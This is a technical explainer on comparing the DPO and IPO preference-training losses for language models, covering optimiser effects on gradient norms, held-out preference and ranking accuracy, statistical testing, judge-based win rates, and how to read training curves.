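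$$-\,\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat s} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, by default 10⁻⁸. If every gradient is 200 times larger, m is 200 times larger and s is 40,000 times larger. The square root of s is then also 200 times larger, and the factor cancels. Kingma and Ba note that the learning rate roughly caps how far any weight moves in one step.

At h = 0 all pairs have the same coefficient within each loss, so the batch gradient under the squared loss is exactly 200 times the gradient under the logistic loss. Two runs that differ only in the loss, with the same seed, first batch and learning rate, therefore make the same first Adam step, apart from the effect of ε. The logged gradient norms at this step might be 0.5 and 100, yet the two models are practically identical after it.

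The constant ε matters only where gradients are tiny. A weight with a logistic gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves half as far as it would without ε, while the squared loss gives the same weight a gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and it moves 99.5 per cent as far. At the smallest beta in Kruzhilov's experiment, the typical gradient was still about 400 times the default ε, although many individual weights may have had much smaller gradients. Kruzhilov also reports that AdamW, a variant of Adam, only partly hides beta's effect on update size, and that the effect reappears at very small values.

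The two runs separate after the first step. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a work on training with low-precision numbers, states that the cancellation is exact only when the factor stays the same at every step and ε is zero. The factor between the two preference losses falls from 200 at h = 0 to 50 at h = 4, and becomes negative once h exceeds 5.

Adam also cannot undo the different weights a loss gives to the pairs in a batch, because it receives only their average gradient. If three pairs have margins of 0, 4 and 10, their logistic coefficients are in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.54, and their squared coefficients are in the ratio 1 to 0.2 to −1. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar limit in forecasting models trained on three data sources of different scales. With a scale-dependent loss, the sources still converged one after another under Adam. With a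 scale-invariant loss, all three reached the threshold together in about 10 steps.

Changes in the norm during a run also affect Adam's steps, because at the default settings its average m covers roughly the last 10 steps, while s covers roughly the last 1,000. Suppose the gradient is steady for 1,000 steps and then falls to a fifth of its size. A few dozen steps later, m has adjusted but s has hardly changed, so Adam's steps are also about a fifth of their earlier length. They take several thousand steps to recover, and many preference-training runs end before then.

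Gradients that keep changing sign also shorten the steps, because they cancel in m but not in s. Kingma and Ba describe this as automatic slowing near an optimum. This slowing should help the squared loss settle around its target margin.

### Clipping before Adam

Gradient clipping also shrinks gradients before the optimiser receives them. PyTorch's clipping function computes a single gradient norm over all the weights, so it scales every weight's gradient by the same factor (*Source code for torch.nn.utils.clip_grad*).

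The table returns to the single pair whose v has length 10, with a clipping limit of 1.

| h | Logistic norm | After clipping | Squared norm | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20 | 1 |
| 4.98 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 100 | 1 |

The logistic coefficient is never larger than beta, so the logistic norm cannot exceed 0.1 × 10 = 1 and clipping never changes it. Clipping shrinks the squared-loss gradient at every step unless h is within 0.05 of its target. (If v had a length of more than 20, the logistic gradient would also start above the limit.)

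Clipping at every step in effect replaces the squared loss with a different one. A pair at h = 0 is five times as far from its target as a pair at h = 4, but after clipping both gradients have a norm of 1. When each batch is a single pair, clipping behaves like the Huber loss from statistics, which is quadratic near its minimum and linear further away. In larger batches, clipping scales the average gradient, so pairs in the same batch keep their relative influence, but differences in gradient norm between batches disappear.

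Those differences can be useful or harmful. Suppose one batch contains unusual answers and its v is four times as long as normal. At the start of training, the logistic norm for that batch is 2 instead of 0.5, and clipping reduces it to 1, which is still twice the usual norm. The squared norm is 400 instead of 100, and clipping reduces both to 1. IPO is therefore better protected from outliers in this set-up, but because of the clipping limit rather than its formula.

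Adam would cancel a constant factor between the clipped gradients, but clipping shrinks the gradient by a different factor at each step. In the table, the squared loss's gradient norm falls from 100 to 20 as h rises from 0 to 4. Without clipping, Adam would respond to this fall with shorter steps for a while, but clipping holds the norm at 1 until h is almost at its target, so the steps don't shorten for this reason before then.

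Clipping can even make two implementations of IPO behave differently. The forms (h − 5)² and (0.1 × h − 0.5)² have the same target, and unclipped Adam would train them in almost the same way. But their starting norms in the example are 100 and 1, so a limit of 1 shrinks the first gradient by a factor of 100 and leaves the second unchanged. A researcher could avoid most of this difference by multiplying one loss by a constant that makes the starting norms equal, or by setting a separate limit for each loss.

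The logged norm may come from before or after clipping. PyTorch returns the norm from before clipping, so a program that logs the returned value will show 100 at the first step of the example, although the optimiser received a gradient with a norm of 1. A program that measures the norm again after clipping will show 1. If any logged values are above the limit, the log shows the norm before clipping. A curve that stays exactly at the limit for many steps almost certainly shows the norm after clipping, and you can't tell from it how large the original gradients were.

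### Which readings are legitimate?

A smaller gradient norm does not make one loss more stable than another. Multiplying the squared loss by 0.01 makes its gradient norm a hundred times smaller, but under Adam without clipping, the run stays almost the same. A small norm can also mean that the loss is barely training the model, which is why the runs with the smallest values of beta in Kruzhilov's sweep had weak gradients.

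Comparing the norm with its own starting value is more informative, provided that the log records the norm before clipping. The two losses should still produce different curves: if v keeps its length, the norm halves at a margin of about 11 under DPO, and at 2.5 or 7.5 under IPO. The relative norm describes progress within a run, but a lower percentage in the IPO run does not mean that IPO is closer to finishing. In practice v also changes during training, so these figures are only a guide, and logged margins are better evidence when available.

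Within a single run, a gradient norm that suddenly rises to ten times its recent median may point to a faulty batch or a learning rate that is too high. The harm such a spike does depends on clipping. In the example above, a tenfold spike at the start would double the clipped norm under the logistic loss but leave it unchanged under the squared loss.

The share of steps on which clipping takes effect can be compared between losses because it describes the training procedure, not the quality of the model. If the share is 0 per cent for DPO and 100 per cent for IPO, any difference in the results could come from the clipping as well as from the loss.

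The size of the weight update is the fairest of these measurements. It is the norm of the difference between the weights before and after an optimiser step, so it includes the effects of the learning rate, Adam and clipping, and it has the same units under both losses. If the updates differ tenfold, the two runs are not training at a similar pace, whatever their gradient norms are. Equal updates can still change a model's answers by different amounts, so drift from the reference model needs to be measured separately.

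### Do the two answers receive unequal gradients?

The rejected answer enters the vector v with a minus sign, so both losses push the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the downward push a negative gradient. They found that methods with a negative gradient, or with answers sampled from the model during training, generally did better than methods with neither.

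Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO pushes too hard on the rejected answer. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and obtain

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(y_w)} \Big/ \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(y_l)} = -\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)}$$

In the trained model of the Canberra example, the preferred answer has probability 0.24 and the rejected answer 0.12, so the derivative for the rejected answer is twice as large. Ma and colleagues conclude that DPO in general has this imbalance towards the rejected answer, but by their formula it occurs only when the preferred answer is more probable. In the reference model, the rejected answer, Sydney, is more probable, so the derivative for the preferred answer is larger.

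The formula gives no reason to prefer IPO to DPO, because the pair's coefficient cancels in the ratio and the squared loss has exactly the same imbalance. The imbalance is in the gradients with respect to the answers' probabilities, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights. For each loss, the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite. To get from probabilities to weights, Ma and colleagues assume that the gradients of different answers' raw scores are similar in length and almost perpendicular to each other. That is a strong assumption for answers that share many of their words.

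Two kinds of correction were tested. "Naive" balancing multiplies the preferred answer's gradient by a factor that grows as that answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor can fall below 1 in the symmetric version but not in the asymmetric version. Balanced-DPO instead changes the loss, giving the two log-ratios weights that add up to 1, with more weight on the more probable answer.

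The first test was an artificial problem with 20 prompts and 20 possible answers. In the second, Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the SafeRLHF dataset and scored its answers with a reward model and a cost model. The last column probably shows the share of safe answers.

| | Artificial problem, reward | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | SafeRLHF, harm (lower is better) | SafeRLHF, "S.R." |
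|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.28 | −0.69 | −1.94 | 68.2% |
| Naive, asymmetric | 4.56 | −0.21 | −2.55 | 77.7% |
| Naive, symmetric | 5.40 | −0.81 | −1.82 | 67.6% |
| Balanced-DPO | 4.45 | 0.78 | −4.13 | 86.2% |

Balanced-DPO did much better than DPO on SafeRLHF. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's HH data, where helpfulness rose from 1.38 to 1.45 and harm fell from −2.98 to −3.81. The symmetric correction was best on the artificial problem but slightly worse than DPO on SafeRLHF, where its validation loss jumped suddenly at times. When Ma and colleagues hid 40 per cent of the prompt-answer combinations in the artificial problem, Balanced-DPO scored 4.68 and DPO 4.71.

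These results are weak evidence that imbalance causes DPO's problems. The tables give one number per method with no spread across seeds, and Ma and colleagues say their budget ruled out larger models and more datasets. Balanced-DPO also changes the scale of the loss. When the two answers are equally probable, it weights each log-ratio by one half, which is the same as ordinary DPO with half the beta. Every method used a beta of 1 in the artificial problem, so even that comparison mixes the effects of rebalancing and a smaller beta. Running ordinary DPO at half the beta would help to separate them.

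## What does held-out preference accuracy measure, and when does it mislead?

Since the losses and their gradients are on different scales, developers often fall back on counting. They keep some preference pairs out of training and count the share on which the finished model's log-ratio margin h is above zero. This share is the held-out preference accuracy. It depends only on the sign of h, and no positive factor can change a sign. Multiplying the margins by beta, or writing the squared loss in another notation, leaves the count as it was. (Training with a different beta changes the model, so it may change the accuracy too.)

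A model that has learned nothing should score 50 per cent, but before training h is exactly zero on every pair, so counting only pairs with h > 0 as correct gives a score of 0. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues count each tie as half a success, so the untrained model scores 50 per cent.

### Two accuracies that can disagree

Ranking accuracy leaves out the reference model. It is the share of pairs on which the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. The two measures differ when the reference model is strongly biased towards the rejected answer, as in this invented pair.

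| | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −40 | −20 |
| Trained model | −58 | −46 | −12 |

Suppose the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers is −20 under the reference model and −12 after training. The margin is h = −12 − (−20) = 8, so the pair counts as correct under held-out preference accuracy. It counts as wrong under ranking accuracy, because the trained model still gives the rejected answer about 163,000 times (e¹²) the probability of the preferred one. Conversely, if the reference gap is +20 and training shrinks it to +15, h is −5 and the pair counts as correct only under ranking accuracy.

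Published comparisons sometimes mix the two measures. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, gives an average preference accuracy of 50.2 per cent before DPO and 57.4 per cent after it. The first figure comes from the earlier model's plain probabilities and the second from the sign of h. This probably does little harm here, because the earlier model measured against itself would score 50 per cent with ties counted as half. But the figures do not show that the DPO model gives the better advertisement the higher probability 57 per cent of the time.

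In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than preference accuracy, because developers sample text from the trained model and not from its ratio to the reference model. That is a fair point about a finished model, but for comparing two losses, held-out preference accuracy has the advantage of isolating what training changed. Ranking accuracy also depends on the scale of the margins. If one model has a margin of 8 on every pair and another has 16, both have a preference accuracy of 100 per cent, but only the second ranks a pair correctly when the reference gap is −12. A smaller beta or tau can therefore raise ranking accuracy just by allowing wider margins.

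### Low ranking accuracies in models up to 2024

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on 1,000 examples sampled from each of six preference datasets. Their models ranged from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models from early 2024, and some were preference-trained. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on the test pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The last column uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum.

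| | Ranking accuracy, summed | Ranking accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Tulu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% |

DPO hardly changed the figures in the table, none of which is far from chance. These models may not have trained on HH-RLHF, so the table does not directly test what models learn from DPO. Results on other datasets varied widely. With averaging, most models reached 90 per cent or more on one synthetic dataset. No model exceeded 3.5 per cent on UltraFeedback, but that test required models to put four answers in exactly the right order, and random guessing would succeed about once in 24 attempts.

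Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they present in detail, the loss fell steadily and the margins widened. But when the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

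This follows from the formula for the loss. On the pair in the first table, the model ranks the answers correctly only once h passes 20. With beta at 0.1, the logistic loss on that pair must fall from 0.693 to 0.127 to reach that point, and at h = 8 it is still 0.371. A larger reference bias requires a still lower loss. In the experiment, the pairs that were hard to correct were also much longer than the easy ones, which is consistent with this because gaps in summed log-probability tend to grow with length.

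As the Canberra pair showed, a model can reach a squared loss of zero and still rank a pair wrongly. Zero loss guarantees the right order only if the target margin exceeds the reference model's bias towards the rejected answer. On the example pair in the first table, the bias is 20, so tau would have to be below 0.025. If the bias is smaller than the target, the model can miss the target somewhat and still rank the pair correctly. With a reference gap of −3 and a target of 5, any squared loss below 4 guarantees the right order, because h is then above 3.

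IPO uses one target for the whole dataset, so perfect ranking accuracy would need a target above the largest bias of any pair. Chen and colleagues mention a separate target for each pair as an alternative. DPO's logistic loss has no fixed target and can in principle overcome any bias if training lasts long enough. Comparing DPO and IPO by ranking accuracy could therefore penalise IPO for stopping at its target, as its loss is designed to do.

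At the DPO optimum, the model's log-probability gap between two answers is the reference model's gap plus log(p/(1−p))/beta, where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer. Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate how high ranking accuracy could go on AlpacaFarm pairs with four human votes each, for five values of beta from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr after DPO, the median ideal accuracy was 99 per cent with summed log-probabilities, and the measured accuracy was 42 per cent.

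That ideal is probably too high, because the calculation set p at 0.999 when all four voters agreed. With beta at 0.1, this adds 69 to the gap, enough to overcome almost any bias. But if the true p is 0.8, all four voters still choose the first answer 41 per cent of the time, and the optimum then adds only 13.9, which would leave the example pair in the wrong order. Assuming 0.999 affects the size of the shortfall but not the low measured accuracies.

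### How large is the sampling error?

A held-out set is a sample, so the accuracy on it has a standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Here a is the accuracy and n is the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 65 per cent, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval is about 62 to 68 per cent. The changes of 0.3 and 0.6 points in the first column of the table on Zephyr and Tulu are well within this noise.

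When comparing two models, the error in the difference between their accuracies matters more. That error depends on whether the analysis accounts for both models being evaluated on the same pairs. Suppose two models have these results on 1,000 pairs.

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 600 | 60 | 660 |
| A wrong | 40 | 300 | 340 |

Model A scores 66 per cent and model B 64 per cent. If each had been tested on its own random set, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points, and the 2-point gap would be only 0.9 standard errors. But 900 of the 1,000 pairs cannot separate the models, because both got them right or both got them wrong. All the evidence lies in the other 100, which split 60 to 40. If the models were equally good, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, so the count for A would behave like the number of heads in 100 coin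 tosses. Statisticians know this comparison as McNemar's test:

$$z = \frac{60-40}{\sqrt{60+40}} = 2.0$$

The same gap is now 2.0 standard errors. That is still borderline evidence, because the exact probability of a split at least this uneven is 5.7 per cent.

The gain from pairing depends on how often the models agree. If they had disagreed on 380 pairs, with one model right on 200 and the other on 180, the gap would still be 2 points but only 1.0 standard errors. Two models trained from the same reference model on the same data will probably agree on most pairs, so the paired test is usually much stronger than the unpaired one. The paired test requires a record of which pairs each model got right, not just the two accuracy percentages.

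If two models disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, a test needs about 2,000 pairs to detect a true accuracy gap of 2 points four times in five. A much smaller set would often miss it. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so a set with many of them needs to be larger. The test also treats both models as fixed, so it does not account for variance between training seeds.

### What the count leaves out

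Accuracy counts a margin of 0.01 the same as a margin of 10. It also doesn't distinguish cases where h is positive but the preferred answer has become less probable, which are common in practice. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) shows preferred answers becoming less probable relative to the reference model during DPO training while the margin keeps growing. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, from a Google DeepMind team, reports the same decline with IPO.

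Wrong labels lower the highest accuracy a model can reach and shrink the differences between models. Suppose 10 per cent of the held-out labels are wrong at random. A model that orders 80 per cent of the pairs correctly will then agree with 74 per cent of the labels (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one that orders 75 per cent correctly will agree with 70 per cent. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, and a perfect model scores only 90 per cent. Disagreement between people has a similar effect. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair and each label is one person's vote, no model can be expected to score above 80 per cent. Most preference datasets record only a single vote or the majority's choice for each pair, as Chen and colleagues note, so the highest reachable accuracy is usually unknown.

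Systematic labeling errors may favor one model over the other, whereas random errors affect both alike. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer, a model that has learned to detect length will score well on held-out labels with the same bias.

Answer length can strongly affect ranking accuracy. On the test pairs of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit answers, every model that Chen and colleagues tested had a summed ranking accuracy between 23 and 25 per cent. GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored 23.9. Choosing the answer to which GPT-2 assigns the lower probability would therefore succeed on about 76 per cent of pairs. That answer is presumably the longer one in most cases, since every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. An accuracy of 70 per cent on this dataset would not be evidence that a model had learned anything beyond a preference for longer answers.

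Measuring h relative to the reference model removes much of this effect, but not all. If training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 300-token preferred answer would gain 3 and a 200-token rejected answer would gain 2. The margin would be 1, so the pair would count as correct even though the model had learned nothing about quality. If training lowered every token's log-probability by 0.01, the same pair would count as wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter would reveal either pattern.

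### Pairs that differ from the training data

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. To test how much this matters, Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree. They trained four small language models with the logistic loss to prefer agreement, then tested them on paraphrases of the same answers.

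| | Original answers | Paraphrased answers, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the sign of h | 100% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy of a separate reward model | 100% | 100% |

The separate reward models started from the same language models and used the same data and loss. They differed only in having an added output layer that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The language models' own margins almost always had the wrong sign on the paraphrases.

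Razin and colleagues trace this to competition between words. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so raising one word's probability lowers those of others, including its synonyms. Training on "I agree" can therefore make a different phrase of agreement less probable. This competition arises in v, the gradient of the margin, which is the same for both losses, so the squared loss probably has the same weakness, though the experiment did not test it.

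Eight handwritten answers are an extreme case, but Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The language models' own margins were again less reliable than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, and also on ordinary held-out pairs. The margins were about as reliable or better on mathematics and code, which are further from the training data in subject. Changing the wording therefore seems to reduce the margins' reliability more than changing the topic does.

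More recent figures also show modest accuracy outside the training data. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for diverse preferences, reports 55.4 per cent accuracy for the margins of Tulu 3 8B after DPO. Separate reward models of about the same size scored 62 to 70 per cent, but their training data also differed.

The most important shift is towards the model's own answers, because those are what users will read. Tajwar and colleagues link the size of this problem to how often the reference model already writes good answers. If it writes them fairly often, a fixed dataset can be enough, but if they are rare, sampling new answers during training generally helps.

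### Can a model classify well and write badly?

Razin and colleagues built a task that separates recognising correct answers from generating them. Each prompt described a network of points and links, and a correct answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect route. Its accuracy on new pairs was 99.3 per cent, averaged over three seeds, but it generated no correct routes.

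Their proof shows why this is possible. A model can have a margin of at least 5 on every pair while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of no more than e⁵, or about 148. If that probability was one in a trillion before training, it is at most about one in 7 billion afterwards. Accuracy compares supplied answers, so a large relative gain on a very improbable answer is enough to rank a pair correctly.

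The DeepMind experiments show a separation on ordinary language tasks. The team trained 770-million-parameter models with the IPO loss, both offline and online. Offline training used a fixed set of preference pairs. Online training used new answers sampled from the model as it changed, labelled by a preference model fitted to the same fixed pairs. A larger preference model, with 11 billion parameters, stood in for human judges. It labelled the original pairs and later compared the trained models' answers with a fixed opponent's on 2,048 prompts.

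The offline models reached 60 to 70 per cent accuracy on the fixed pairs, while the online models stayed at or below about 50 per cent but generally wrote better answers. Among the offline models alone, accuracy had little correlation with generation quality. This second result matters more for comparing DPO with IPO, because both are normally trained offline.

These were single runs, and accuracy was measured on 256 pairs from the training data, not on held-out pairs, so an accuracy of 65 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An error of that size cannot explain the difference between online and offline models, but it could hide a weak correlation among the offline models.

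Chen and colleagues found that the relation between ranking accuracy and answer quality can change within one run. They followed a Pythia 2.8B model through an epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers at each checkpoint. Both measures rose at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but quality fell, even though the test loss was still improving. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired before preference training. This experiment used ranking accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about the sign of h.

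### Win rates and their judges

The usual measure of generation quality is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that it is the only evaluation that follows from preference data alone. They require an evaluation to weight each answer by how often the model writes it. They also require that, when each model always gives one fixed answer, the score rises with the probability that people prefer the first model's answer to the second's. They prove that only a win rate, or a version of it that first applies an increasing function to each preference probability, meets both requirements.

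Accuracy fails the second requirement. For example, suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. Everyone prefers A to B and B to C, but the data compare only A and B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Trained model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The margin on the pair has risen from 0 to 0.69, so accuracy is 100 per cent and both losses have fallen. But the trained model writes the worst answer 85 per cent of the time. It would win only 28 per cent of comparisons against the reference model, counting ties as half.

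Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers should not choose checkpoints by the loss alone. They also cite earlier evidence from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that accuracy correlates little with win rate. That paper compared DPO, IPO and SLiC on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

The result can depend on the opponent and the judge, and their theorem specifies neither. Human judges are the accepted standard, but they are expensive, and their verdicts depend on who they are. Language models are cheaper but have biases of their own. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which language-model judges failed to detect that an answer had ignored its instructions.

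Some biases are easy to remove. Suppose two models are equally good, but on 20 per cent of prompts the judge chooses the first answer regardless of quality. If model A always comes first, its win rate will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent. Showing every pair in both orders brings the average back to 50 per cent.

A judge's preference for long answers is harder to deal with. If the judge chooses the longer answer on 20 per cent of prompts and splits the rest evenly, and model A's answers are always longer, A again wins 60 per cent, and swapping the order of the answers makes no difference. This is a danger when comparing DPO and IPO, because averaging log-probabilities over tokens can change the length of the answers. A simple check is to compare the models on prompts where their answers have similar lengths, though those prompts may not be typical.

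A judge may also share the biases of the training labels. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback pairs, so when GPT-4 judges models trained on them, a high win rate may partly reflect biases the models learned from those labels. A second judge from another developer, or a small sample of human verdicts, would help to estimate how much of the win rate comes from these biases.

Win rates also have sampling error. At a win rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is 2.2 points with 500 prompts and 1.1 points with 2,048. If the DPO and IPO models are each compared with the same opponent on the same prompts, the paired test applies too.

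### Why keep measuring accuracy?

Measuring accuracy takes little compute. A language model can score all the tokens of an existing answer in one pass, but it has to generate a new answer one token at a time, and computing a win rate then also requires a judge. If developers store the reference model's log-probabilities, they can measure accuracy on thousands of pairs at every checkpoint.

Held-out preference accuracy is also the right measure for some uses. Developers sometimes use a preference-trained model's margins to choose the best of several answers that another model has written. *RMGAP* tested this too, and the models with both results at hand ranked in the same order as on pairwise accuracy. Tulu 3 8B after DPO came last on both, and scored 31 per cent on choosing the best answer.

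When comparing losses, held-out preference accuracy is mainly useful for finding failed runs. An accuracy of 95 per cent on the training pairs and 55 per cent on held-out pairs suggests that the model has memorised its training data. An accuracy of 35 per cent on held-out pairs like those used in training probably means that a program has swapped the preferred and rejected answers, since a model that had learned nothing would score about 50. If DPO reaches 65 per cent on 1,000 held-out pairs and IPO reaches 51, the difference is more than six standard errors, even when the two results are treated as independent. The IPO run has then probably learned very little from the pairs, and its settings need checking before anyone pays to measure a win rate.

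## How should the training curves be read?

A training curve plots one measurement against the number of training steps. The logistic and squared losses produce curves of different shapes even when both runs are healthy. Modeling a single preference pair is enough to show why.

### One pair under continuous gradient descent

Suppose training uses only one pair and plain gradient descent, with steps so small that h changes smoothly. Let k be the squared length of v, the gradient of h, and assume that k stays constant. The margin then grows at a rate of k times the pair's coefficient:

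$$\text{IPO: } \frac{dh}{dt} = 2k\left(\tfrac{1}{2\tau} - h\right) \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{dh}{dt} = k\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Starting from h = 0, the solution for IPO is

$$h = \frac{1}{2\tau}\left(1 - e^{-2kt}\right)$$

so the distance to the target halves at regular intervals. For DPO, writing u for beta × h gives

$$u + e^{u} = 1 + k\beta^2 t$$

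This has no simple solution for h, but it gives the time needed to reach any margin. In the table, beta and tau are both 0.1.

| Margin h | kt under IPO | kt under DPO | DPO time divided by 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 20.5 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.35 | 53.4 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 89.2 | 0.45 |
| 4.95 | 2.30 | 113.5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | never | 271.8 | 1.36 |
| 20 | never | 838.9 | 4.19 |

IPO is halfway to its target when kt is 0.35. DPO reaches the same margin when kt is 53, which is about 154 times as long. Most of this delay comes from the factor of 200 between the starting coefficients, which Adam largely cancels. The last column approximates Adam's effect by dividing the DPO times by 200. After this adjustment, DPO reaches every margin earlier than IPO, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot.

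The curves still have different shapes after this correction. Under IPO, the margin takes almost twice as long to go from 4 to 4.95 as from 0 to 4, then levels off at 5. Under DPO, the margin also grows more slowly over time, but it never stops growing. Once h is large, each doubling of the training time adds about 7 to the margin. A DPO margin that is still rising at the end of training is therefore not evidence that the run was too short.

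The contrast is weaker on real data. If one label in ten contradicts the others, the DPO margin also levels off, at 22 in the earlier example, while IPO's levels off at 4. A held-out pair's margin moves only to the extent that its gradient overlaps with those of the training pairs, so a held-out margin below the target is normal. If the overlap is half of k, the held-out margin moves half as far, and an IPO run with a target of 5 levels off at 2.5 on that pair.

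### Which curves are worth logging?

Five measurements on held-out data have the same meaning under both losses: preference accuracy, the average h, the log-probability of the preferred answers, the log-probability of the rejected answers, and drift from the reference model. The first four need only the held-out pairs. Drift usually requires the model to write new answers to held-out prompts, so developers may prefer to measure it at only a few checkpoints.

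The average h should be plotted without the factor beta. TRL logs beta × h as the "reward margin", which is misleading when beta differs between runs. For example, a DPO run with a beta of 0.01 and an average h of 50 has a reward margin of 0.5, while a run with a beta of 0.5 and an average h of 4 has a reward margin of 2. On a chart of reward margins, the second run appears to have learned four times as much, although the first run's average h is more than twelve times as large.

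With IPO, if a program multiplies h by tau, a run that reaches its target exactly has a reward margin of tau × 1/(2 tau) = 0.5, whatever tau is. Runs that reach target margins of 5 and 50 would therefore end at the same height on the chart. With DPO, the scaled margin gives the implied preference probability, but it cannot show how far the model has moved.

### Why can the preferred answer become less probable?

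As in the Canberra example, h can be positive even when the preferred answer has become less probable. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change by −10 and −14, h is 4, the same as if they change by +3 and −1. In the first case, however, the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less probable. The two log-probabilities therefore need separate curves.

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) worked out how a single gradient step changes each answer. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, so that v = $g_w - g_l$. For a small step,

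$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right) \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where C is the learning rate times the pair's coefficient. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much a step that raises one answer also raises the other. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. Suppose that the squared lengths are 4 for the preferred answer's gradient and 9 for the rejected answer's.

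| Dot product | Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer | Change in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2C | −7C | +9C |
| 5 | −C | −4C | +3C |

The margin grows in both rows, but when the gradients overlap more, the preferred answer loses probability. (If the two lengths were swapped in the second row, both answers would gain probability.)

In the second row, the preferred answer loses a third of a unit of log-probability for every unit that h gains. If the gradients stayed fixed, an IPO run that stopped at h = 5 would reduce the preferred answer's probability by a factor of about 5, and a DPO run that continued to h = 20 would reduce it by a factor of almost 800. Log-probability falls at the same rate per unit of h under both objectives, so IPO limits the damage only by stopping the margin's growth earlier.

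Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 with DPO to label the sentiment of short statements. The preferred answer became more probable when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less probable when both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". The fall was larger for longer endings. Words that the two answers share have very similar gradients, which raises the dot product. However, the overlap measured in the runs with shared endings was too small for the formula to predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the approximation for small steps is too loose.

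Their log-probability plots for a larger model, Mistral 7B, also show how units can confuse a comparison. The DPO curves are sums over whole answers, on an axis marked from −130 to −150. The IPO curves are averages per token, on an axis marked from −5 to −10, because TRL's IPO code averaged over tokens. For an answer of 40 tokens, a drop of 1 on the IPO axis equals a drop of 40 on the DPO axis. (By their account, Azar and colleagues came to favour averaging after the original paper, because it improved IPO's results.)

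### Where does the lost probability go?

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so if both answers in a pair become less probable, other answers must become more probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines "likelihood displacement" as a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability as the loss falls. The paper calls this benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

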